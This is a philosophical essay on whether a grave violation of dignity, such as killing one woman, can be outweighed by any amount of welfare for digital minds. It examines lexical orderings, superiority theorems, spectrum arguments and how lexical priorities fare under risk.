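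Institutions may be able to express respect even if they have no feelings. A law against selling organs, for example, may express the view that bodies are not merchandise, and the officials who apply it may share that view. But an agency can also express respect while doing something terrible. It could carry out S(n) solemnly, name a hospital after the woman and declare a day of mourning. It could also act in secret, so that nobody felt insulted. Neither the honours nor the secrecy would make the killing acceptable to those who think it wrong.

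A further difficulty is that when a choice is forced, refusing to compare leads to R only if R is what would happen anyway. Suppose an automated laboratory will carry out S(2,000,000) tonight unless its director switches it off. If the director refuses to think about the trade, the woman dies. Raz observes that people who face unranked options usually leave things as they are, but Reiff doubts that this could be more than a rule about the burden of proof. In the laboratory, such a rule would favour the killing.

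The director needs a reason to reach for the switch. She might have a duty to stop the machine from killing the woman, or she might judge that R is the better outcome at every n. She can act on either reason even if the agency she works for has never respected anyone.

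## Strict lexical priority and how it can be represented

If R is the better outcome no matter how much welfare the killing would produce, the director of the automated laboratory has a reason to switch off the machine. Lexical priority is the simplest ranking with this result.

### Two scores in a fixed order

Give each outcome two scores, written (d, w). The dignity score d is 0 if nobody suffers a grave violation, −1 if one person does, −2 if two people do, and so on. The welfare score w is the number of good years that the outcome adds. A lexical ordering compares the dignity scores first and turns to welfare only if they are equal:

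(d₁, w₁) is better than (d₂, w₂) if d₁ > d₂, or if d₁ = d₂ and w₁ > w₂.

In the standard case, R = (0, 0) and S(n) = (−1, n). Since 0 is greater than −1, R is better whatever the value of n. (Subtracting the fifty years that the woman loses would change S(n) to (−1, n − 50), but R would still be better.) Welfare still matters when outcomes have the same dignity score. If the woman will be killed whatever the agent does, (−1, 2,000,000) is better than (−1, 0).

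A lexical ordering ranks every pair of outcomes, so it leaves none incomparable, although people who give dignity this kind of priority sometimes describe it as beyond comparison with welfare. If two outcomes have different dignity scores, those scores determine which is better. If their dignity scores are the same, the welfare scores determine it, and if those are the same too, the outcomes are equally good. The ordering has no rate of exchange between dignity and welfare, because no number of good years equals one step on the dignity scale.

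In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) points out that such an ordering violates continuity, which roughly means that tiny changes in an outcome never make its rank jump. Suppose that dignity scores can be fractions, and consider outcomes that add a million good years and have dignity scores of −0.1, −0.01, −0.001 and so on. All of them are worse than (0, 0), however small the violation, but removing the violation entirely gives (0, 1,000,000), which is better than (0, 0).

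### Strong and weak superiority

Philosophers have claimed a similar priority for many other goods. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, cite W. D. Ross, who thought that no amount of pleasure equals any amount of virtue. On his view, virtue is strongly superior to pleasure (Griffin's trumping), since even the smallest amount of virtue outranks any amount of pleasure.

Griffin finds weak superiority, which he calls discontinuity, more plausible. On this view, enough of the first good outranks any amount of the second. His example is fifty years of life at a very high level, with satisfying personal relations, an appreciation of great beauty and the chance to accomplish something, which he thinks are better than any number of years barely worth living. This doesn't commit him to saying that a single afternoon at that high level is better than a million years barely worth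 living.

Both relations are exceptions to the way people usually weigh goods. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz imagine someone who prefers a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen. Adding enough days to the Copenhagen trip would presumably change her mind. Such goods have the *Archimedean property*, which means that for any amount of one good, some amount of the other is at least as good.

Knutsson (2016) applies the same distinction to the standard case, in which a bad thing competes with a good one. He cites Jamie Mayerfeld, who holds that no amount of lifelong bliss for others could counterbalance the lifelong torture of one person. Knutsson also separates an unrestricted view, on which no good of any kind could counterbalance certain evils, from a restricted view, which rules this out only for some kinds of good. Someone who believes that no gain in welfare could make up for killing the woman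 holds at least the restricted view, but can still think that some other kind of good might make up for it.

Strong superiority would make R better even if the violation were trivial. Weak superiority avoids this, but it protects the woman only if one killing is "enough". A single killing may well be enough if the word refers to the gravity of the violation, but if it refers to the number of victims, she may have no protection at all. Suppose that each killing subtracts one point from the value of an outcome, and that gains in welfare can add up to any total below ten points but never to ten. Then no gain makes up for ten killings, but a large enough gain makes up for nine or fewer, so a woman who is the only victim is not protected.

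This also requires a surprising view about how values combine. Jensen (2007), in *Superiority in Value and the Repugnant Conclusion*, proves that weak superiority collapses into strong superiority if a principle called Independence holds. According to this principle, adding the same thing to two options never changes which is better. Jensen's proof concerns two goods, but the reasoning carries over to killings and gains:

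1. Suppose that k good years make up for one killing, so that a package of one killing and k good years is at least as good as no change.
2. By Independence, adding a second such package to both sides preserves the ranking, so two packages are at least as good as one.
3. Two packages are therefore at least as good as no change, and by repeating the step, so are ten packages or a million.

If some gain can make up for one killing, then a large enough gain can make up for any number of killings. A defender who would allow one woman to be killed for a large enough gain, but not ten, has to reject Independence and say that an exchange which was acceptable nine times becomes unacceptable the tenth, even though the victim and the gain are just like the earlier ones. Griffin denies that his discontinuity depends on extra amounts of the lesser good being worth less and less. Jensen's result suggests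 that if each addition has the same value, discontinuity becomes trumping, and that any discontinuity short of trumping puts an upper limit on the total value of the lesser good.

Griffin also describes a form of discontinuity in which, so long as there is enough of one good, any amount of a second outranks any *further* amount of the first (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). For example, someone might accept that a starving population's need for food can justify some intrusion on people's dignity, but deny that extra luxuries for a comfortable population ever could. This view would favour R if the digital minds are already well off, but would leave the choice open if they have very little.

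### Infinite disvalue, ordered pairs and bounded welfare

Someone who accepts that R is better at every n still has to explain why, and different methods of assigning numbers to outcomes give different explanations. Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* compares several of these methods, using a choice between killing one innocent person and giving any number of people a mild headache.

One proposal is that a death has infinite disvalue, so no finite number of headaches can be as bad. A second uses ordered pairs, ranked by the first number and then, if those are equal, by the second. A death scores (−1, 0) and n headaches score (0, −n), so the death is always worse. A third uses a single finite scale on which each additional headache counts for less. If one headache has a value of −1, two have −1½, three have −1¾ and so on, a death at −2 is worse than any number of them.

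The same numbers work for gains if the first good year adds 1 point, the second ½, the third ¼ and so on, and each killing subtracts 2.

| Outcome | Infinite disvalue | Ordered pair | Bounded welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| One killing, one good year | −∞ | (−1, 1) | −1 |
| One killing, two good years | −∞ | (−1, 2) | −½ |
| One killing, three good years | −∞ | (−1, 3) | −¼ |
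| Two killings, three good years | −∞ | (−2, 3) | −2¼ |

R ranks highest in every column, but the column for infinite disvalue has a defect. Minus infinity plus three is still minus infinity, and so is twice minus infinity. Two killings are therefore no worse than one, and if the killing will happen anyway, a million good years for the digital minds make the outcome no better. Smith notes that using several orders of infinity might fix the first problem. But as they stand, these numbers express respect for dignity poorly, since they imply that an agent who has already killed one woman has no reason to spare the next.

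Ordered pairs avoid both problems. They also support a different account of why welfare loses. On Smith's reading, a death is not a thousand times or infinitely many times as bad as a headache. A headache simply has no moral significance unless people have taken appropriate precautions against loss of life. For the standard case, this would mean that the good years are real and valuable to the minds who live them, but can't count in favour of an outcome that involves killing someone to get them. (When the outcomes are uncertain, ordered pairs run into serious difficulties of their own.)

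Bounded welfare can represent lexical priority without infinite values or a second scale. Its drawback, as Smith says, is that it places different value on the well-being of different people. In the series above, the tenth good year adds only 1/512 as much as the first, although it may be just as good for whoever lives it. A series that shrinks more slowly would delay this decline but couldn't avoid it, because if every good year added at least some fixed amount, however small, enough of them would exceed two points.

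A defender might reply that nobody in particular has to be tenth. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz observe that when equal units of pleasure make up a whole, each unit can be credited with an equal share of the whole's value, even if each added unit raises the total by less than the one before. So if ten people each enjoy one good year, each year could count for about a fifth of a point. This removes the favouritism, but each person's good year now counts for a fifth of what it would if nobody else had one.

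Nebel (2022), in *Totalism without Repugnance*, objects to this kind of dependence. Intuitively, the value of benefiting someone shouldn't depend on how many people on distant planets enjoy the same benefit. Bounded welfare makes it depend on that, so whether a large benefit can justify a small intrusion on dignity depends on it too. For example, if reading a line of a stranger's diary subtracts 1/500 of a point, one good year makes up for it in a world with no other welfare. But if ten good years already exist, any number of further years adds less than 1/512 of a point in total, which is not enough.

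The columns for ordered pairs and bounded welfare rank the five outcomes in the same order, and would still do so however many killings and good years we added. Someone could therefore treat the bounded numbers as mere labels for positions in a ranking. The shrinking steps would then have no meaning, and nobody's well-being would count for less, but this is the lexical ordering in a different notation. Bounded welfare is a separate explanation of why R is better only if later good years really do add less.

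### When welfare would never matter

Even if the ordered pairs are coherent, a lexical ordering can be too powerful. Rawls uses one in his theory of justice, which puts a principle of equal liberty before one about economic and social inequalities. A society may arrange inequalities of wealth and authority only in ways consistent with equal liberties. For Rawls, a later principle counts only once a society has fully satisfied every earlier one that applies.

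He admits that this seems to offend "our sense of moderation and good judgment". He also warns that later principles never come into play unless the earlier ones have a limited application and set definite requirements that people can fulfil. Equal liberty can come first because a society may be able to satisfy it. If the principle of utility came first, every later principle would be redundant, because there would always be more utility to pursue.

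Dignity faces the same difficulty if it comes in degrees and the aim is to have as much of it as possible. Suppose a hospital can spend its budget on better medicines or on thicker curtains around the beds, and each increase in thickness makes undressing slightly more private. If privacy adds even a thousandth of a point to the dignity score, the hospital must keep buying curtains until no further improvement is possible. The medicines would give patients years of good life, but those years count only between options with exactly equal dignity scores, and with scores this fine there may never be a tie. The ordering also gives the wrong result for the diary, because it makes reading one line worse than forgoing a billion good years.

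The scores at the start of this section avoid these results because only grave violations lower d. Both of the hospital's options have a dignity score of 0 as long as the existing curtains are adequate, so it should choose the medicines. Reading the diary for a billion good years is also better than not reading it. Killing the woman still lowers d to −1, and no value of n makes up for that. Nebel suggests something similar for goods within a life. People can be more or less autonomous, but the most important question might be whether they are autonomous *enough*, which is a yes-or-no question.

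One drawback of making dignity a requirement is that someone must say where grave violations begin. Lesser violations can still count, because w could include them as losses to weigh against gains in welfare. But then a large enough gain in welfare could outweigh a violation just short of the line, while no gain could outweigh one just over it, even though the two violations may hardly differ.

It also matters whose conduct the requirement covers. If d counts every grave violation in the world, as a score for outcomes naturally would, it is unlikely ever to reach 0. A government could always prevent one more murder by hiring more police, and it would have to do so before spending anything on parks or concerts. If d also counts accidental deaths, the government would have to fund lightning conductors before parks too. On the same score, killing one person would be better whenever it prevents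 two killings. A requirement that the agent herself not commit grave violations is much easier to meet. In the standard case, she meets it by refraining, and welfare can guide everything else she does. This fits Rawls's warning well, but it makes d less a measure of how good the world is than a record of whether one agent has done her duty.

Rawls concludes that a lexical order, in general, "cannot be strictly correct", though it may be a good approximation under special conditions. He was ordering principles for the basic institutions of a society, which have to work for people who disagree about how to balance competing values. A simple order is useful for that purpose, but its usefulness is not evidence that a single killing outranks an unlimited gain.

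### From the ranking to a prohibition

Suppose R is better than S(n) for every n. People are sometimes permitted to choose the worse of two outcomes, so concluding from this ranking that the killing is forbidden requires a further principle about what people may do.

The most familiar principle is that an agent must always bring about the best outcome available. It rules out S(n), but it also requires agents to maximize welfare whenever their options are tied on dignity. If the woman could give all her savings to a super-beneficiary without anyone violating her dignity, and the super-beneficiary would gain more than she lost, she would have to do so. Someone who relied on lexical priority for protection against the utility monster would be protected from being killed, but could still be required to make herself poor.

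A weaker principle forbids people only from choosing an outcome with a lower dignity score when one with a higher score is available. Under this principle, the agent must not kill the woman, and she may keep her savings.

Lexical priority can also be represented without reference to the value of outcomes. Smith first defines it as a relation between moral requirements. He calls one requirement lexically prior to another if people must uphold it at the expense of the other, no matter how many times they violate the other as a result. To fit this into decision theory, he assumes that the priority reflects a difference in value, but he acknowledges that others might say that enough headaches are worse in total than a death and that killing someone to prevent them is still wrong. Smith also cites the legal writer Thomas Starkie, who held in 1824 that a court must never deliberately convict an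 innocent person, however many guilty people it could convict in the process. A judge can follow that rule without believing that the outcome is better when those guilty people go free.

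## The argument from small steps against lexical priority

A ranking that puts grave violations ahead of all welfare has to separate them from lesser wrongs, which enough welfare can outweigh. Critics attack this separation by linking a grave wrong to a trivial harm through a series of cases, each only slightly less bad than the one before. Philosophers call this a sequence argument or a spectrum argument. Knutsson (2021), in *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory*, sketches one that leads from torture through serious diseases and severe headaches to a mild headache. A series for dignity might consist of these acts, each done to one person without her consent and for the benefit of others:

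1. killing her in an experiment
2. holding her captive for the rest of her life
3. holding her captive for a year
4. holding her captive for a day
5. humiliating her in front of her colleagues
6. pretending not to hear her greeting
7. keeping her in a slightly stuffy room for an hour

The argument then has two premises:

1. However many people suffer one of these acts, it would be worse if some larger number suffered the next act on the list.
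2. "Worse than" is transitive: if X is worse than Y and Y is worse than Z, then X is worse than Z.
3. Therefore, some number of people in stuffy rooms is worse than one killing.

The first premise looks plausible at each step. It seems worse for a thousand people to each lose a year to captivity than for one person to lose the rest of her life. If a thousand cases of each act always outweighed one case of the act before it, a billion billion stuffy rooms would outweigh the killing. A billion billion is far more people than have ever lived, but the standard case sets no limit on the number of digital minds.

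Some philosophers accept conclusions of this kind. Alastair Norcross claims that enough very small harms can morally outweigh any harm to a person, and he thinks that consequentialists, at least, should agree. In *Aggregating harms*, Carlson (2008) replies that Norcross's main argument relies on a false assumption, and that it is plausible that killing an innocent person is worse than giving any number of people a mild headache. But anyone who agrees with Carlson still has to say which premise of the sequence argument is false.

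### What must happen between neighbours

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove several theorems about such series. These concern goods, so each item is now the good of sparing one person the act. They assume that the ordering of goods is transitive and complete, where "complete" means that of any two items, at least one is at least as good as the other. They also assume that any finite collection of items forms a whole with its own place in the ordering, and that more of the same good is always better. Sparing a million people a stuffy room is therefore an item too, and it is better than sparing 999,999.

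Strong superiority here means that sparing *one* person death is better than sparing any number of people a stuffy room. Weak superiority means that sparing *some* number of people death is better than sparing any number of people a stuffy room. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that the first item in a series can be strongly superior to the last without any item being strongly superior to the next, although a huge drop seems impossible without a huge step. They give a deliberately artificial example with three items worth 5, 3 and 2, in which each further copy of an item adds half as much as the copy before. The table applies their numbers to a shortened list.

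| Good | One person | Two people | Three people | Limit that the total never reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing people death | 5 | 7½ | 8¾ | 10 |
| Sparing people a day's captivity | 3 | 4½ | 5¼ | 6 |
| Sparing people a stuffy room | 2 | 3 | 3½ | 4 |

Sparing one person death is worth 5, which is more than sparing any number of people a stuffy room. Yet sparing three people captivity is better than sparing one person death, and sparing three people a stuffy room is better than sparing one person captivity. So sparing someone either death or captivity is not strongly superior to sparing people the next milder harm in the sequence.

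There is weak superiority, however. Sparing two people death is worth 7½, and sparing people captivity can never reach 6. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that this is unavoidable: if the first item in a finite series is weakly superior to the last, some item is weakly superior to its immediate successor. The earliest version of their work, *On Millian Discontinuities*, contains a short proof, which goes as follows for the list of seven acts:

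1. Suppose that sparing people death is weakly superior to sparing them a stuffy room. Go down the list to the first act, B, for which sparing some number of people death, m, is better than sparing any number of people B. Let A be the act just before B.
2. If A is the killing itself, the proof is finished. If not, sparing people death is not weakly superior to sparing them A, so sparing enough people A is at least as good as sparing m people death.
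3. Sparing m people death is better than sparing any number of people B. By transitivity, sparing enough people A is also better than sparing any number of people B.

A defender of dignity who accepts the assumptions must therefore reject the first premise at some step. They must accept that, for some pair of neighbouring acts, sparing enough people the graver act is better than sparing any number of people the lesser one.

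### Independence and the size of the break

How drastic that break has to be depends on *Weak Independence*, the principle that if X is at least as good as Y, then replacing Y with X never makes a whole worse. The numbers in the table violate this principle. Sparing three people the room is at least as good as sparing one person captivity, so replacing each of three people spared captivity with three people spared the room should give a result that is at least as good. But sparing nine people the room is worth less than 4, and sparing three people captivity is worth 5¼.

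If Weak Independence is true, such replacements are always allowed, and the exchange rates multiply. This is how six steps at a thousand to one produced a billion billion stuffy rooms. As long as every step has a finite rate, so does the whole series. So if sparing one person death is better than sparing any number of people a stuffy room, there must be strong superiority between two neighbours in the series.

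Jensen's proof that weak superiority collapses into strong superiority relied on full Independence, under which removing what two wholes have in common also preserves their order. Cato (2026), in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*, shows that Weak Independence, which allows only replacement, is enough. If k copies of B are at least as good as one copy of A, we can replace m copies of A one at a time, each with k copies of B, so mk copies of B are at least as good as m copies of A. Cato concludes that, under Weak Independence, even weak superiority between the ends of a series requires strong superiority between two neighbours.

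Weak Independence also extends the argument from discomforts to the good years in the standard case. Suppose that K people sitting in stuffy rooms is worse than one killing, and that K digital minds could each gain a good year by enduring an hour of equally mild discomfort. The good years and the discomforts together would surely be better than nothing. If we replace the K discomforts with one killing, which by hypothesis is less bad, we get S(K), one killing and K good years. By Weak Independence, S(K) is at least as good as the outcome it replaced, so it is better than R.

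### Accepting a sharp break

The most direct reply is that one of the steps involves a break. Under Weak Independence the break is severe, and the critic can make it look worse by adding intermediate cases. If it falls between a year's captivity and a day's, we can insert 364 days, 363 days and so on. Then, for some number of days, say 200, sparing one person 200 days of captivity is better than sparing any number of people 199 days. A defender would have to spare one person 200 days rather than spare a billion people 199 days each, because of a one-day difference in the length of captivity.

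The break would be easier to accept if something important disappeared at that point. Griffin, as Jensen quotes him, suggests stopping a similar series of steps where people can no longer appreciate beauty, form deep relationships or accomplish something with their lives. A defender of dignity might point to the ability to direct one's own life, but people can lose this ability gradually. Jensen points out that on an additive version of Griffin's view, a life with the smallest trace of one superior value is better than any number of lives without any. On a parallel view of dignity, the slightest loss of control over one's life would be worse than any number of humiliations.

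Without Weak Independence, the break requires only weak superiority, which Jensen thinks is no sign of a radical difference in value. Weak superiority depends on how the values of copies add up, not on how much single items differ. Suppose each copy of X adds 2 points, while one copy of Y is worth 3 but any number of copies of Y add up to less than 6. One X is worse than one Y, yet X is weakly superior to Y, because three copies of X are worth 6, which is more than any number of copies of Y. So there can be a break even when neighbours differ only slightly in value.

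In *Millian Superiorities*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz say they disagree about how to interpret this result. According to Jensen, Rabinowicz accepts that an item can be weakly superior to another that is only marginally worse, while Arrhenius takes the theorem as evidence against superiority wherever such a series exists. In their later paper they allow that the answer may vary with the kind of good. Weak superiority between two pleasures of nearly the same intensity seems implausible, but it may be less troubling for goods such as achievement. Dignity seems more like achievement than like pleasure in this respect, but we cannot infer from the similarity where the break should fall.

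John Broome and Rabinowicz suggest in an appendix to *Millian Superiorities* that the break need not always fall in the same place. They compare attributes of an outcome, such as people's freedom or satisfaction, instead of separate goods. The theorem about weak superiority still holds from any fixed starting point. But one attribute can be weakly superior to another from every starting point at which it can improve, even if no attribute in the sequence is weakly superior to the next from every such point. Safety from killing could therefore be weakly superior to comfort everywhere, with the break just above privacy in one society and just below it in another. The defender need not draw one line for all circumstances, but she still has to draw one in each.

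### Giving up independence

Someone who rejects Weak Independence can keep every break weak, but then, as with bounded welfare, the importance of a wrong depends on what else happens. If there is a weak break between a year's captivity and a day's, the total value of sparing people a day's captivity has an upper limit. Suppose a government plans to lock up a billion people for a day each. Once enough of them have been spared, sparing one more adds almost nothing.

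This is especially awkward for someone who believes in dignity. She wanted to stop large numbers from outweighing one woman's claim, but now large numbers reduce the significance of each prisoner's claim. She could say that every prisoner has an equally strong complaint against the government, however bad the outcome is overall. But then the complaint has a force that the ranking of outcomes doesn't capture.

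### Unranked and vague steps

Another reply is to give up completeness. If a year's captivity for one person and a day's captivity for a billion people are unranked, the chain of "worse than" breaks without either being worse. But as in Parfit's series of populations, the two must remain unranked however many people are held for a day. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang admits that persistent parity is generally implausible, though she thinks it might be plausible in a spectrum.

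Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also prove a version of their theorem that does not assume completeness. They call one good *minimally superior* to another if there is some amount of the first that no amount of the second is better than. If the first item in a series is minimally superior to the last, some item is minimally superior to its successor. Unranked pairs therefore make the break less severe but don't remove it, since the lesser good only has to fail to be better.

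Hájek and Rabinowicz help explain why every step can nevertheless look convincing. They argue that some populations in Parfit's series are only "almost better" than their predecessors, and that this relation is not transitive. Suppose that six orderings of the seven acts are rationally permissible, each with a strong break at a different one of the six steps. At each step, five of the six orderings rank enough cases of the lesser act as worse than one case of the graver act. Yet all six rank one killing as worse than any number of stuffy rooms, because each has a break somewhere between the two.

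This is close to what the woman's defender wants, since the killing is worse in every permissible ordering and nobody has to accept a break at any particular step. But each ordering still contains a strong break between two neighbours, and anyone who adopts that ordering must accept that break. People may also disagree without limit about a day's captivity, so the ranking offers little guidance about the less serious violations that officials are more likely to face.

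The six orderings could also be six ways of making "worse" precise. It would then be true that there is a break, but its location would be indeterminate. Thomas (2021) argues in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?* that spectrum arguments differ formally from the paradox of the heap, but that at least some arise from vagueness, which may often be the most natural diagnosis.

Knutsson examines a different approach, on which statements can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. Whether the sequence argument is valid then depends on the version of transitivity used. On one version, the conclusion drawn from two comparisons must be at least as true as the product of their degrees of truth. If each of six comparisons is true to degree 0.9, the conclusion is guaranteed to be true only to degree 0.53. Knutsson shows that, on this version, it can be true to a high degree that enough of the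 first bad is worse than any amount of the last, even though the same claim is less true of every pair of neighbours. But if the claim about the first and last bads is completely true, the argument is valid again. A defender who relies on this reply can therefore say only that the priority of dignity is almost true.

A few philosophers, including Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, have used spectrum arguments against transitivity itself. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, replies that variations on their arguments would force them to say that something good is worse than something that isn't good. He thinks this is impossible and rejects the spectrum arguments instead.

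### A kind of act without neighbours

Lastly, a defender may deny that the wrong of killing the woman belongs on a list of harms. The series ranks acts by how much their victims suffer or lose. The defender might say that what matters is whether someone uses a person without her consent, and that this is a yes-or-no question, so no act can be slightly less of a use than another.

Brief detention is a hard case for this view. Suppose a researcher locks a woman in a comfortable room for ten minutes because her presence keeps a machine running, and the machine gives digital minds a billion good years. He uses her without her consent, just as the killer does. If the kind of act alone explains why killing her is wrong at every n, then detaining her for ten minutes is also wrong at every n, which few people would accept. But if the detention is permissible because it is brief, its length matters,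 and the critic can build a new series from ten minutes to a lifetime without changing the kind of act.

Minor deception raises the same problem. A psychologist tells a volunteer that a study is about vocabulary when it is about memory, because the truth would spoil the result. The volunteer agreed to take part, but not in a study of memory. Many people would allow this for a modest gain in knowledge if the psychologist explains afterwards. They would not allow a lie that leads the volunteer to undergo brain surgery. Since both are deceptions for the benefit of others, the difference must lie in what is at stake for the volunteer.

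The defender could limit the priority to killing, where the reply is more convincing. An act either kills someone or it doesn't, and many people think that a surgeon may not kill a dying patient for her organs even if she has only an hour left. But then the woman has no similar protection against a permanent coma. If the defender adds comas, the critic will restart the series by asking about a coma of forty years, then thirty-nine, and so on.

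She can also say that her claim is about what people may do, not about how bad the outcomes are. *Two Dogmas of Deontology* (2008) separates two objections that people often combine, one to adding up harms and benefits when judging how good an outcome is, and one to adding them up when deciding what is permissible. Someone who makes only the second objection can accept that enough stuffy rooms are worse than a killing and still deny that anyone may kill to prevent them. The theorems do not refute this position, because they rank only outcomes. But she must give up the claim that R is the better outcome at every n, and she still has to explain why a ban can be overridden when the act is ten minutes' detention but not when it is a killing.

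## Lexical priority when outcomes are uncertain

In the standard case, the woman is certain to die under S(n) and certain to live under R. Outside thought experiments, agents almost never have such certainty. Someone who drives to work may kill a pedestrian, and a data centre that provides billions of good years for digital minds may electrocute one of its technicians. If no gain in welfare can justify killing a person, a defender of dignity still has to say what risk of killing someone, if any, a gain can justify. The same question arises if the defender bans certain acts instead of ranking outcomes, because an agent can also be unsure whether an act falls under the ban.

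### Three answers

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers an act that would do a great deal of good but has some probability p of violating a requirement with lexical priority. He thinks there are three natural views:

- *Zero risk tolerance* forbids the act whenever p is above 0, however much good it would do.
- *Maximal risk tolerance* lets enough good justify the act unless p is exactly 1.
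- A *risk threshold* forbids the act regardless of the good when p is above some limit t, and lets enough good justify it when p is below t.

In *Morality Under Risk*, Lee-Stronach (2018) finds that Shelly Kagan posed a similar three-way choice, which Frank Jackson and Michael Smith refined in 2006. As Huemer describes their example, a skier is about to kill several people, perhaps intentionally. Jackson and Smith assume that an absolutist would forbid killing him if he means no harm, and ask how sure the agent has to be of his intent. Many absolutists would allow the killing either way, so Huemer prefers the example of criminal trials, with the rule that nobody may knowingly punish an innocent person.

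Zero tolerance for the risk of violating a duty forbids nearly every act. Any act might break a promise the agent has forgotten, and no trial evidence completely rules out the defendant's innocence. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, quotes Kagan's description of people who stay "huddled in the corner, not daring to move" for fear of killing someone.

Maximal tolerance forbids almost nothing, because outcomes are almost never certain. Even in the standard case, the researcher could say that the woman has a one-in-a-trillion chance of surviving, and a large enough n would then justify the experiment.

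A threshold looks more sensible. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000, or 0.0001, and a government is considering two independent policies. Each would give digital minds a billion good years, and each has a probability of 0.00009 of killing someone. Both are below the limit, so the government may adopt either. But the probability that at least one of them kills someone is

1 − (1 − 0.00009)² ≈ 0.00018,

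which is above the limit, so the government may not adopt both.

This violates a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is appropriate to do A whether or not one does B, and appropriate to do B whether or not one does A, then it is appropriate to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude acts that interfere with each other. If cutting either the red wire or the blue wire defuses a bomb but cutting both sets it off, then cutting the red wire is appropriate only if one doesn't cut the blue one. The two policies don't interfere, since each has the same benefits and risks whatever happens to the other.

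Thresholds for duties to act have the opposite defect. Huemer imagines a donor with $20,000 who believes that a great work of art outranks any amount of lesser good. Two artists need $10,000 each, and each has a chance just below the threshold t of producing a masterpiece. Supporting only one would be a mistake, because the money would do more good if given to the poor. But supporting both raises the chance of at least one masterpiece above t, so the donor should support both.

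A defender could reply that the limit applies to a series of acts taken together, so the government may adopt the second policy only if it has not adopted the first. Huemer answers by imagining a court system that convicts people only when the probability of innocence is below a thousandth of the limit. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, that probability must be below 1 in 10 million. But just over a thousand convictions at about that risk would raise the combined probability of punishing an innocent person above the limit, and the courts would have to stop convicting people.

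It is also unclear whose acts belong to the series. If everyone's acts count, each conviction raises the standard of proof for every later jury. If only the jury's own acts count, two juries with the same evidence may need different standards. In Huemer's example, one jury may convict at a 95 per cent probability of guilt, while another needs 99 per cent because it has already convicted someone who had a 4 per cent chance of being innocent.

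### Limiting the ban to intended harm

Zero tolerance would be less demanding if the ban covered only harm that the agent intends. The doctrine of double effect draws this line. It forbids intentionally harming the innocent but sometimes allows harm that the agent foresees as a side effect of pursuing a good aim. The deaths of the pedestrian and the technician would then fall outside the ban. An agent who is uncertain about outcomes presumably still knows what she intends.

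Huemer reports that Jackson and Smith doubt that people can be certain even of this, since some intentions may be unconscious. He thinks a more serious objection is that an agent can fully intend to harm someone without knowing whether the harm is of the forbidden kind. Suppose the researcher has a consent form with the woman's signature, but there is a one in a thousand chance that somebody forged it. He intends to operate on her brain but cannot be certain that she has agreed, so he needs to know how much doubt about her consent the ban allows.

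He can't excuse himself by saying that her lack of consent was no part of his plan. Huemer considers a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering, then claims it made no difference to him whether the inhabitants were innocent, since his plan would have worked just as well if they had all been soldiers. Nobody who accepts the doctrine would excuse him, because he had good reason to believe that they were innocent. This again raises the question of how probable their innocence had to be for his reason to count as good enough.

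### Infinite disvalue and separate expected values

Decision theorists usually assess a risky act by its *expected value*, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. This method fails if a killing has infinite disvalue, because infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity.

Lee-Stronach illustrates the failure with an official deciding whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars. Passengers would enjoy their trips slightly more, but some pedestrians might misjudge the cars' speed. The official thinks that no amount of passenger satisfaction could justify a death. Suppose each option may cause one extra death, with the probabilities below. Suppose also that a death counts as −1 on the dignity scale and that the faster trips are worth 10 units of welfare.

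| | Probability of a death | Expected value with infinite disvalue | Separate expected values (dignity, welfare) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher limit | 0.05 | −∞ | (−0.05, 10) |
| Present limit | 0.01 | −∞ | (−0.01, 0) |

With infinite disvalue, the two options tie, and would still tie if the higher limit were almost sure to kill someone. Some philosophers conclude that both options are forbidden. Lee-Stronach replies that under expected value theory, people should choose the option with the highest expected value, however low, so the official may choose either. He calls this the *permissiveness problem*.

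He attributes the problem to the infinite values and replaces them with ordered pairs. Under *lexicographic expected utility*, which Martin Smith also adopts, the official calculates one expected value for dignity and another for welfare, then compares the options on dignity first and on welfare only if they tie. The present limit then ranks higher, as it should. If two options carry exactly the same risk, as with the two wirings of the laboratory machine, the extra good year decides between them.

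Some defenders of dignity may dislike a rule that always permits at least one act. Lee-Stronach imagines an agent who must play Russian roulette on someone with either five or six bullets in the revolver. The agent should use five, which gives the victim some chance of survival. But defenders of dignity can still say that both acts are wrongful, and that the agent has grounds for shame and perhaps owes compensation.

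However, separate expected values do not make small risks acceptable. If S(n) has a probability p of killing the woman and is sure to produce n units of welfare, it scores (−p, n), while R scores (0, 0). R ranks higher whenever p is above 0, even if p is one in a trillion and n is a trillion. Smith gives the example of an agent who could take a short drive to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache. The agent would have to leave the friend in pain because the drive carries a one in 10 million chance of a fatal accident. Two routes to the pharmacy hardly ever carry exactly the same risk, so a driver would always have to take the safer one, no matter how small the difference or how long the detour.

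### Leaving out negligible risks

Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, argues that theories with lexical priorities can still give satisfactory guidance. As Smith reports, his solution is to leave out of the decision any outcome whose probability is below a threshold. Smith builds the same idea into the rule of choice, which works as follows:

1. List the possible outcomes of each act, with their probabilities.
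2. Set aside every outcome whose probability is below the threshold.
3. Raise the probabilities of the remaining outcomes in proportion, so that they add up to 1.
4. Calculate the expected values for dignity and welfare, and rank the acts by dignity first.

If the threshold is one in 5 million, the agent may ignore the fatal accident, so the drive scores (0, 0) and beats leaving the friend with a headache, which scores (0, −1). Smith allows but does not require people to ignore a negligible risk, so the agent may drive but need not. Killing the woman with certainty remains forbidden at every n.

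Smith keeps negligible outcomes on the list because new evidence can make them important. Suppose an act has three possible outcomes, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.0099 and 0.0001, and the threshold is 0.001, so the third is negligible. If the agent learns that the first will not happen, the probability of the third rises to 0.01, ten times the threshold. An agent who had deleted the third outcome from the start could not calculate its new probability.

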